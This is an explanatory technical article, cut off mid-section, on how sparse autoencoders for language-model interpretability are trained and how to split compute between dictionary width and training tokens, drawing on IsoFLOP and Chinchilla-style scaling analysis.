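# Compute-optimal training of sparse autoencoders

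## What a sparse autoencoder is and what must be chosen before training one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network that takes a vector of numbers from inside another neural network and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions from its own large dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each direction will match something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of computation, and compute-optimal training means using a given amount of computation to make the final error as low as possible. The main choice is how to divide that computation between a larger dictionary and more training data. Developers of language models face a similar choice between model size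 and training text, and in 2024 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both applied the language-model methods to SAEs.

### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation. The model that supplies the activations is called the subject model.

Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

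A common explanation starts from the idea that models represent features as directions. A feature here is a property that the subject model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Its direction can point anywhere in the $d$-dimensional space and need not line up with a neuron. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Only $d$ directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly present too. If features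 are rare, few are present at once and the interference stays small.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They warn that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. Neurons that respond to several features can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions produce such neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes.

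If superposition holds, recovering the features is an older problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) treats each activation as a combination of a few unknown vectors from a large set, and the task is to find that set from the activations alone. An SAE is an approximate method for this that uses little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger iterative solvers partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because a stronger solver might extract features that the model itself cannot access. One direction their SAE found responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction was active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way.

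### The two layers

Write $x$ for an activation and $n$ for the width of the SAE, the total number of hidden units. (Papers also write $F$, $m$ or $D$ for it, or call it dictionary size.) The first layer, the encoder, turns $x$ into $n$ numbers, and the second, the decoder, turns those numbers back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

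Each hidden unit is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is used to compute the activation of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Many papers, including Anthropic's, call the latents "features". The distinction matters when studying width, because a latent may not capture a feature of the subject model. The researcher chooses the width, but nobody knows how many features there are to find.

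The function $\sigma$ and the training loss must keep the latents sparse, meaning that each latent is inactive on most tokens. Researchers mainly do this in one of two ways.

The older way uses a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

A larger coefficient $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The average number of latents active per token, written L0, is a result of training and cannot be set beforehand. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, used $\lambda = 5$ and ended with fewer than 300 latents active per token. This value of $\lambda$ is meaningful only given how the paper first rescaled the activations. The paper also multiplied each latent's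 penalty by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making latents small and directions long.

The second way is TopK. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's study, keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

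The penalty is no longer needed, and L0 is $k$. This makes it easier to compare SAEs of different widths. Under an L1 penalty, changing the width can change the sparsity as well as the reconstruction error, and the two effects are then hard to separate.

### An example by hand

Suppose an SAE with $n = 5$ latents and $k = 2$ receives the activation $x = (1, -2, 2)$. The offsets are zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each latent. Each direction has length 1, and a latent's score is the dot product of its direction with $x$.

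| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −2.8 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $2.0 \times (0,0,1) + 2.2 \times (0.6,-0.8,0) = (1.32, -1.76, 2)$. It misses $x$ by $(-0.32, -0.24, 0)$, a squared error of $0.1024 + 0.0576 = 0.16$.

Latent 1 illustrates interference. Its direction overlaps with that of latent 4, so 2.2 units along direction 4 already amount to 1.32 units along direction 1. Latent 4 therefore already covers everything that latent 1's score reflects, and TopK correctly discards latent 1. A plain ReLU with the same weights would keep it, making the reconstruction overshoot to $(2.32, -1.76, 2)$ and raising the squared error to 1.80. Training would have to learn a negative offset for latent 1 to keep it inactive.

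The L1 penalty also pulls latents below their correct values, as the same example shows. Direction 3 is perpendicular to direction 4, so we can choose the value of latent 3 independently of latent 4. The best value minimises $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. This is below the correct value of 2 for every positive $\lambda$. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and it adds reconstruction error even when the SAE has found exactly the right direction.

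Normalized MSE gives the squared error of 0.16 a scale by dividing it by the error of always guessing the mean activation. If the mean over the dataset were zero, that guess would have a squared error of $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$ on this token, and the ratio would be about 0.018. Researchers usually average both errors over many tokens before dividing. Explained variance (EV) is one minus this ratio, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, which is about 98% here. Real SAEs do worse. Templeton and colleagues report an EV of at least 65% for each of theirs.

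A dead latent is one that has not activated over a long sample of tokens, which Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both set at 10 million. It takes as much compute to train as any other latent but contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

### Width against training tokens

Before training an SAE, one must choose which layer of the subject model to read, how sparse the latents should be, how wide to make the SAE and how long to train it. Training length is the number of training tokens $T$, which is the number of activations the SAE processes during training, counting repeats. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) distinguishes $T$ from the number of distinct activations, which can be much smaller.

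Width and training tokens compete for the same money. With the input dimension and the other settings held constant, Templeton and colleagues note, the compute cost scales with the product of the two:

$$C \propto n \times T .$$

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. By this rule, the same amount of compute could also have trained an SAE with 1 million latents on 640 billion tokens, or one with 160 million latents on 4 billion tokens. The allocation problem is to determine which combination is best.

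Training a wide SAE briefly is risky because a latent's own weights improve mainly on the tokens where it is active, and each latent may be active on too few. If $k$ latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on $kT/n$ tokens over the run. Under a fixed budget, doubling $n$ halves $T$, so this average falls to a quarter. With $k = 32$, for example, it would be about 20 million tokens per latent for the narrowest of the three SAEs, 80,000 for the one OpenAI trained and 800 for the widest.

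Averages make rare latents look better than they are, and rare latents are the usual reason for wanting a wide dictionary. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* notes that an SAE can learn a feature only if it encounters that feature in its training activations. The histograms of Bricken and colleagues show a group of mostly interpretable latents that were active on roughly one token in 100,000. Such a feature would appear about 80,000 times in their run of 8 billion tokens, but only 800 times in a run of 80 million. They report that more data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret, though they call that judgement subjective. Without enough data, a very wide SAE learns blurred latents for rare features and may have many dead ones, so some of the compute goes into width that the SAE does not use.

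A narrow SAE has the opposite problem, with plenty of data but too few latents to represent the features in it. Bricken and colleagues kept finding more features, and rarer ones, as they widened their dictionaries up to 131,072 latents for a layer of only 512 neurons. A narrow dictionary misses such features and also distorts the latents it does have. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations that contained two perpendicular features. The first was present on 25% of inputs, and the second appeared only alongside it, on a fifth of those inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature, but the trained latent also included the second at about a quarter of the first's strength.

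A short calculation shows that this is no accident of training. Let the latent have a single direction for encoder and decoder, tilted from the first feature towards the second by an angle $\theta$. The first feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the second on 5%, so the squared length that the latent captures is on average

$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 .$$

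This is largest where $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, which gives $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues observed. The mixed latent minimizes squared error, so more training tokens would only bring the SAE closer to it.

Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and they tested for it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and measured how much of the change in the old latents lay along the directions of the new ones. Across widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it did not vanish at any width. Every SAE trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones also used more compute. The experiment therefore supports making SAEs wider, but it doesn't show whether the extra width is worthwhile when compute is fixed and a wider SAE must train on fewer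 tokens.

Width still causes problems when data are plentiful. Chanin and colleagues contrast hedging with absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. For example, a latent for American cities fails to activate on "New York" once New York has a latent of its own. Absorption comes from the pressure towards sparsity and gets worse as the SAE gets wider, and training for longer doesn't obviously fix it either.

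For language models, the standard way to solve this kind of problem is IsoFLOP analysis, which trains models of many sizes on equal compute and picks the size with the lowest loss. This is sensible because the loss measures the quality of a language model's predictions, which are what the model is for. Nobody needs an SAE's reconstruction, because the original activation is already available. Gao and colleagues write that "latents are the important artifact of training" and call the compute-optimal recipe "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, since a wider SAE has an easier task at the same $k$. In the example above, two active latents out of five allow 10 possible pairs; two out of ten would allow 45, making a closer fit easier. In the limit, an infinitely wide SAE could place a latent at every point of the space and reconstruct perfectly with $k = 1$ without finding any structure.

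Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as their guide because, in their experience, dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had "little confidence" that the measure was optimal. The procedure used for language models therefore transfers easily enough to sparse autoencoders. It is harder to know whether its answer still holds when the product is the set of latents rather than the model's predictions.

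## How IsoFLOP analysis divides compute in language models

The developer of a large language model usually knows its training budget in advance, from the number of chips it has and how long it can use them. It can train its largest model only once, so it must choose the model's size and the amount of training text without trying the alternatives. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made this choice at DeepMind by training over 400 smaller models and extrapolating from them. IsoFLOP analysis is one of the three methods they used.

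In this section, $n$ is the number of parameters in a language model, the numbers that training adjusts. It plays the part that width plays for an SAE. $T$ is again the number of training tokens. (Papers on language models usually write $N$ and $D$.) Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, and training a language model takes about

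$$C \approx 6nT .$$

The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

### The procedure

1. Fix several compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.
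2. At each budget, train models of many sizes, giving each one the tokens that the budget allows, $T = C/6n$. At $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, a model with 100 million parameters gets 10 billion tokens and one with 400 million gets 2.5 billion.
3. Plot the final loss against the logarithm of model size. The runs at one budget form a U-shaped curve, the IsoFLOP profile. Models on the left have too few parameters, and models on the right have seen too little text. Fit a parabola to the curve.
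4. Take the size at the parabola's minimum as the optimal size for that budget. The budget then gives the optimal number of tokens.
5. Plot the optimal sizes against the budgets, with both axes logarithmic, and fit a straight line. This is a power law, and extending the line predicts the optimal size for a larger budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal model size $n$ grows as $C^{0.49}$ and the optimal number of training tokens $T$ as $C^{0.51}$. The exponents sum to one because $n$ times $T$ is proportional to $C$. With ten times the compute, the optimal model is therefore about three times as large and is trained on about three times as much text. Resampling the data gave a range of 0.46 to 0.53 for the size exponent. The same IsoFLOP analysis gave a size exponent of 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

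Every point on a profile needs its own complete training run, because a longer run stopped early is a poor substitute for a short one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, normally falls towards the end of training, and Hoffmann and colleagues matched this decay to each run's number of tokens. When they planned the decay for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one, the loss was noticeably worse.

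"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its prediction by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the new allocation of compute may not explain the whole improvement.

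### The parametric law and its optimum

IsoFLOP analysis doesn't need a formula for the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried one, fitting all their runs at once with

$$L(n,T) = E + \frac{A}{n^{a}} + \frac{B}{T^{b}} .$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much the model size or data increases. For a language model, it should correspond to the unpredictability of text itself, since the preceding words don't always determine the next one. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited training.

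The formula gives the best split directly. Write the cost as $C = \kappa nT$, where $\kappa$ is 6 for language models, and substitute $T = C/(\kappa n)$:

$$L(n) = E + A\,n^{-a} + B\left(\frac{\kappa}{C}\right)^{b} n^{b} .$$

As $n$ grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by $n$ gives

$$aA\,n^{-a} = bB\,T^{-b} .$$

At the optimum, then, making the model 1% larger and the run 1% shorter removes as much loss from one term as it adds to the other. Solving for $n$ and $T$ gives

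$$n_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}, \qquad T_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{a}{a+b}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b}} .$$

The data exponent $b$ is in the numerator for size because, when loss falls quickly with more data, a small increase in data is enough to shrink the data term in proportion to the size term. Most of a growing budget can then go to size. If $a = b$, size and tokens grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays constant. The constants $A$, $B$ and $\kappa$ affect the optimal size and number of tokens at a given budget, but not the exponents with which they grow.

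*Skaling* (2026) fits a more flexible law, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to another power before adding $E$. It shows that the optimal split has the same form. This holds for any transformation that keeps losses in the same order. For example, dividing an SAE's squared error by a constant to get normalized MSE can't move the minimum of an IsoFLOP profile.

### A worked example

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the law from the published plots and obtained

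$$L(n,T) = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{n^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{T^{0.3658}} .$$

Take a budget of $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, so that $nT = 10^{20}$. Putting five sizes into the formula produces an IsoFLOP profile:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 billion | 400 | 0.455 | 0.153 | 2.425 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 | 0.357 | 0.197 | 2.372 |
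| 2 billion | 50 billion | 25 | 0.281 | 0.254 | 2.352 |
| 4 billion | 25 billion | 6.3 | 0.221 | 0.328 | 2.366 |
| 8 billion | 12.5 billion | 1.6 | 0.173 | 0.422 | 2.413 |

A parabola through these five points, with size on a logarithmic scale, has its minimum at 2.13 billion parameters. The closed form gives 2.14 billion parameters and 46.8 billion tokens, about 22 tokens per parameter. The size exponent is $0.3658/0.7136 \approx 0.513$, so multiplying the budget by 100 makes the optimal model 10.6 times as large and the optimal number of tokens 9.4 times as large. At Chinchilla's own budget, the formula gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind used.

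The bottom of the profile is quite flat. The model with 4 billion parameters is nearly twice the optimal size, yet its loss is only 0.013 above the minimum. Under this law, the part of the loss above $E$ falls as $C^{-ab/(a+b)}$ when compute is divided optimally, so an optimally divided budget only 13% smaller would give the same loss. An error of a factor of two in model size therefore wastes fairly little compute. The flatness also makes the minimum hard to locate, because small random differences between runs can move it a long way.

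In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) applied IsoFLOP analysis to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Even small models came close to the lowest attainable loss, which made the profiles so flat that the optimal sizes were highly uncertain.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter summarizes the Chinchilla results. From their training curves, Hoffmann and colleagues projected 8.0 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters, 205 billion for one with 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion. The ratio barely changes because the two exponents are nearly equal. The value of 20 comes from the fitted constants, so it applies to a particular kind of data and model. Besiroglu and colleagues point to later work that found a lower ratio was best for higher-quality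 text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule minimises training loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them for much longer than is optimal under the rule.

A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can work well even where its scaling is wrong. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that the optimal model size rose from about 2.5 million parameters at $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs to about 700 million at $10^{19}$. If training takes $6n$ FLOPs per token for a model with $n$ parameters, the best ratio fell from about 80 tokens per parameter to between 3 and 4. Yet training every model on 20 tokens per parameter kept the loss within 1% of the fitted optimum, so near-optimal loss is weak evidence that the exponents are right.

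### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave quite different advice. It found that optimal model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$, so ten times more compute should buy a model about five times larger but only about twice as much data. It also recommended stopping training well before convergence, when the loss was still about 10% above the value it would converge to. GPT-3 followed this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

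Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations at $10^{21}$ FLOPs. A model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and read losses from the middle of it, which made the losses for short runs higher than necessary.

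Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two web text datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then changed one thing at a time. Their starting point corresponds to Kaplan's exponent of 0.88, before the batch-size correction that lowered it to 0.73.

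| Set-up | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a prediction. That layer accounted for roughly 10% of the compute of the larger models and roughly 90% for the smallest. They also used the same length of warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, in every run. Small models had to train for longer than was otherwise best to get past it, which inflated their optimal token counts. The batch size, the number of tokens processed before each adjustment to the model's weights,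 was also fixed, so small budgets allowed only a few hundred adjustments. Porian and colleagues corrected this last problem by choosing the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size.

These errors changed the exponent because each was worst for small models. An error that shrinks as models grow changes the slope of the line through the minima, and extrapolating that line makes the mistake larger. If the error were equally bad at every size, it could raise all the losses without moving the minima.

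### Checks on the Chinchilla result

Chinchilla's analysis also contained a mistake, in the parametric fit rather than the IsoFLOP profiles. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train the Chinchilla model. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 usable data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the law. The size exponent rose from 0.454 to 0.513, and the implied ratio fell to about 20 tokens per parameter.

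They traced the error to two causes. The fitting program had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, and the paper had rounded its constants too heavily. Early stopping also explained the narrow range that DeepMind had reported for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have needed about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) decoded 115 points from the IsoFLOP figure and reached a similar conclusion, with an exponent of about 0.50 and a range about 0.045 wide.

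Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from a standard calculation based on the models' dimensions. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 with either set of counts. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew, because a fixed number is a larger share of a small model's count.

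The final loss is harder to forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as the ones the standard procedure chose. When extrapolated, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei varied only the constants, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the formula may also be slightly wrong, because the optimal model size grew more slowly than a power law predicts at their highest budgets.

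### Assumptions that an SAE may break

IsoFLOP analysis is useful only if lower loss means a better model, which researchers can sometimes check directly. Amram and colleagues compared their generated jets with real ones on five physical quantities and found that the match improved as the loss fell. But the choice of measure can change the result. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images and obtained a size exponent of 0.427 from the loss on text but 0.570 from the loss on mixed data. For an SAE, a measure of latent quality could likewise have a different optimum from reconstruction error.

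The method also compares losses across sizes. Language models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, have the same prediction task regardless of size, but a wider SAE has an easier task than a narrower one at equal $k$. This could shift the minimum of the profile towards wide SAEs.

The closed form also requires training compute to be proportional to size times tokens. An SAE's encoder and decoder meet this condition if every latent is used in the calculation for every token. But running the subject model to obtain the activations takes the same compute per token at any SAE width. If the budget includes that compute, it acts much like the fixed number that Schaeffer and colleagues added to every parameter count, and the optimal ratio can change with the size of the budget.

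Porian and colleagues' results show that the fitted exponent depends heavily on tuning every run about equally well. Using a single learning rate for SAEs of all widths could favour some widths and produce a false exponent. Dead latents create a related problem. If wider SAEs have a larger share of them, the nominal width overstates the number of working latents by an amount that grows with width.

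Finally, the Chinchilla runs covered less than one pass through the training text, and Hoffmann and colleagues left repeated passes to future work. If an SAE is trained on repeated activations, the data term $B/T^b$ counts each repeat as much as a new activation, so fitting the law to such runs requires separately accounting for how useful repeats are.

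## What a training run costs, and designs that lower the cost

The rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token also gives a first estimate for an SAE. The encoder and decoder each have $dn$ weights, where $n$ is again the width, so training on one token takes about $6 \times 2dn = 12dn$ FLOPs. The actual compute can be very different for two reasons. Most of those operations multiply by zero, and an efficient program can skip them. The subject model also has to run to produce the SAE's training data, a step that language-model training doesn't need.

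### Six matrix operations

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides an SAE training step into six main computations. Each is a multiplication involving a $d \times n$ matrix, which takes $2dn$ FLOPs per token if the program multiplies every entry. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, GPU routines that handle only the $k$ latents that TopK keeps.

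| Operation | What it computes | Dense cost per token | Cost with sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | The scores of all latents | $2dn$ | $2dn$ |
| Decoder forward pass | The reconstruction | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
| Decoder gradient | How to adjust the decoder | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
| Latent gradient | How the loss depends on each latent | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
| Encoder gradient | How to adjust the encoder | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
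| Pre-bias gradient | How to adjust the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ | $2dn$ | $2dn$ divided by the batch size |

Four of the operations shrink to $2dk$ because a latent that TopK sets to zero adds nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient. Computing the pre-bias gradient also takes less work because the pre-bias is the same for every token, so the program can sum the gradients over the whole batch and then multiply by the encoder matrix once.

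The encoder forward pass stays dense because finding the $k$ largest scores requires computing all $n$ of them. The other five of the six operations can shrink to almost no compute, so the total can fall by at most a factor of six. With 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, the reduction by this count is already a factor of 5.98.

Gao and colleagues confirm that the encoder pass accounts for much of the remaining compute. The scores it produces also take up much of the memory. In an SAE with 16 million latents, their usual batch of 131,072 tokens produces about 2 trillion scores. They split their largest SAE into 512 parts to train it. They report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. Their extra loss term for reviving dead latents adds only about 10% to the compute, because it reuses the scores from the encoder pass.

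Sparse kernels reduce the compute per latent from $12d$ to about $2d$ FLOPs per token, but the total is still proportional to $n$. If the SAE accounted for all the compute, using them would have the same effect as multiplying the compute budget by about six, and the exponents of the optimal split would not change.

### Running the subject model

Producing an activation means running the subject model up to the layer that the SAE reads. This takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, because the subject model only makes a forward pass and doesn't learn. Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers with about 218 million parameters each, and its activations have $d = 4096$ numbers. Reading the activation after layer 16 takes $2 \times 16 \times 218$ million, or about 7.0 billion FLOPs per token. (This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text,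 which is small for short passages.)

Training a dense SAE with 32,768 latents takes $12 \times 4096 \times 32{,}768$, or about 1.6 billion, FLOPs per token. This is less than a fifth of the compute used in its training run.

| Width | SAE, dense (billion FLOPs) | Share of total | SAE, sparse kernels (billion FLOPs) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1.6 | 19% | 0.27 | 4% |
| 131,072 | 6.4 | 48% | 1.1 | 13% |
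| 1,048,576 | 52 | 88% | 8.6 | 55% |
| 16,777,216 | 825 | 99% | 137 | 95% |

The two costs are equal at about 142,000 latents for a dense SAE and about 852,000 with sparse kernels, or about 35 and 208 times $d$. For a model with Llama's proportions, this multiple is about 2.2 times the number of layers that must run for a dense SAE, and 13 times with sparse kernels. The SAE's own cost therefore starts to dominate at a much smaller width on an early layer than on a late one.

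### How generation cost moves the optimum

Let $g$ be the cost of generating one activation and $\kappa$ the SAE's training cost per latent per token, so $\kappa$ is $12d$ for a dense SAE and about $2d$ with sparse kernels. The budget is now

$$C = (g + \kappa n)\,T .$$

Suppose that the loss follows the same kind of law as in language models, $L = E + A n^{-a} + B T^{-b}$. Substituting $T = C/(g + \kappa n)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

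$$-aA\,n^{-a-1} + bB\,T^{-b}\,\frac{\kappa}{g+\kappa n} = 0,$$

and multiplying by $n$ gives

$$aA\,n^{-a} = bB\,T^{-b}\,\frac{\kappa n}{g+\kappa n} .$$

The fraction on the right is the SAE's share of the compute per token. In the language-model case, $g$ is zero and the fraction is one, so with a fixed compute budget, a 1% larger model trains on 1% fewer tokens. If the SAE accounts for 19% of the compute, making it 1% wider raises the compute per token by 0.19%, and the run loses only 0.19% of its tokens. Because widening the SAE removes fewer tokens, the optimum moves towards wider dictionaries.

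Raising $g$ also has an opposing effect, because generation then uses more of the budget and leaves fewer tokens, which makes each remaining token more valuable. Writing $T$ out in full shows which effect is stronger. The right-hand side becomes $bB\,C^{-b}\,\kappa n\,(g+\kappa n)^{b-1}$, which falls as $g$ rises whenever $b$ is below one. Every exponent fitted to language models is well below one, so at a fixed total budget, a higher $g$ increases the optimal width as well as the ratio of width to tokens.

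For example, suppose $a = b = 0.35$, close to the language-model values, and the budget is one for which 32,768 latents would be optimal if generating activations took no compute. With dense training on Llama's layer 16 and the same total budget, the optimum rises to about 83,000 latents. This makes the SAE about two and a half times as wide but reduces the number of training tokens by only 22%.

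Generation cost also changes how fast the optimal width grows with the budget. While $g$ is much larger than $\kappa n$, the number of tokens is roughly $C/g$ regardless of width, and the condition gives $n_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b/(1+a)}$. With the same made-up exponents, width then grows as $C^{0.26}$. Once the SAE accounts for most of the cost, width grows as $C^{0.5}$, as it would without generation. A developer who included generation cost, fitted a line to small runs and extended it to a very large budget would therefore choose an SAE that is too narrow.

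### Sharing activations

Developers rarely train only one SAE. They may want several sparsities at the same layer, or an SAE at every layer, and one run of the subject model can supply activations for all of them. Each SAE's share of the generation compute is then $g$ divided by the number of SAEs. If six SAEs share Llama's layer-16 activations, each one's share is about 1.2 billion FLOPs per token, less than the 1.6 billion that a dense SAE with 32,768 latents uses. In the made-up case, with the same budget per SAE, the optimum falls from 83,000 latents back to about 48,000. Training 32 SAEs, one per layer, requires running every layer, which takes about 14 billion FLOPs per token, or 0.44 billion per SAE.

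Storing activations and using each one several times also reduces the compute needed to generate activations per training token, but the stored activations can take up several terabytes of disk space, according to *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*.

Sharing activations between SAEs complicates IsoFLOP analysis. In a sweep, a developer can generate enough activations for the narrowest SAE, which has the longest run, and reuse some of them for the wider ones. Because the SAEs share the compute spent on generation, it is reasonable to compare them on their own FLOPs alone. But if the developer then trains one large SAE on fresh activations, all of $g$ counts toward that run's compute, and the best width is larger than the sweep would predict.

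Comparisons between SAE designs usually leave out the compute for generating activations too. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) excludes the subject model's forward pass from its compute measurements because it is the same for every method. That is fair for ranking designs trained on equal numbers of tokens, but it exaggerates the share of total compute saved by a more efficient design.

### Switch SAEs

Gao and colleagues hoped to see SAEs combined with mixture-of-experts models, in which each input uses only part of the network. Mudide and colleagues combined them in the Switch SAE to remove the dense encoder pass, which remains even with sparse kernels.

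A Switch SAE divides its $n$ latents among $M$ small TopK SAEs, called experts. For each activation, a small network called the router computes a probability for every expert:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big) .$$

Only the expert $i^*$ with the highest probability runs, and the reconstruction is

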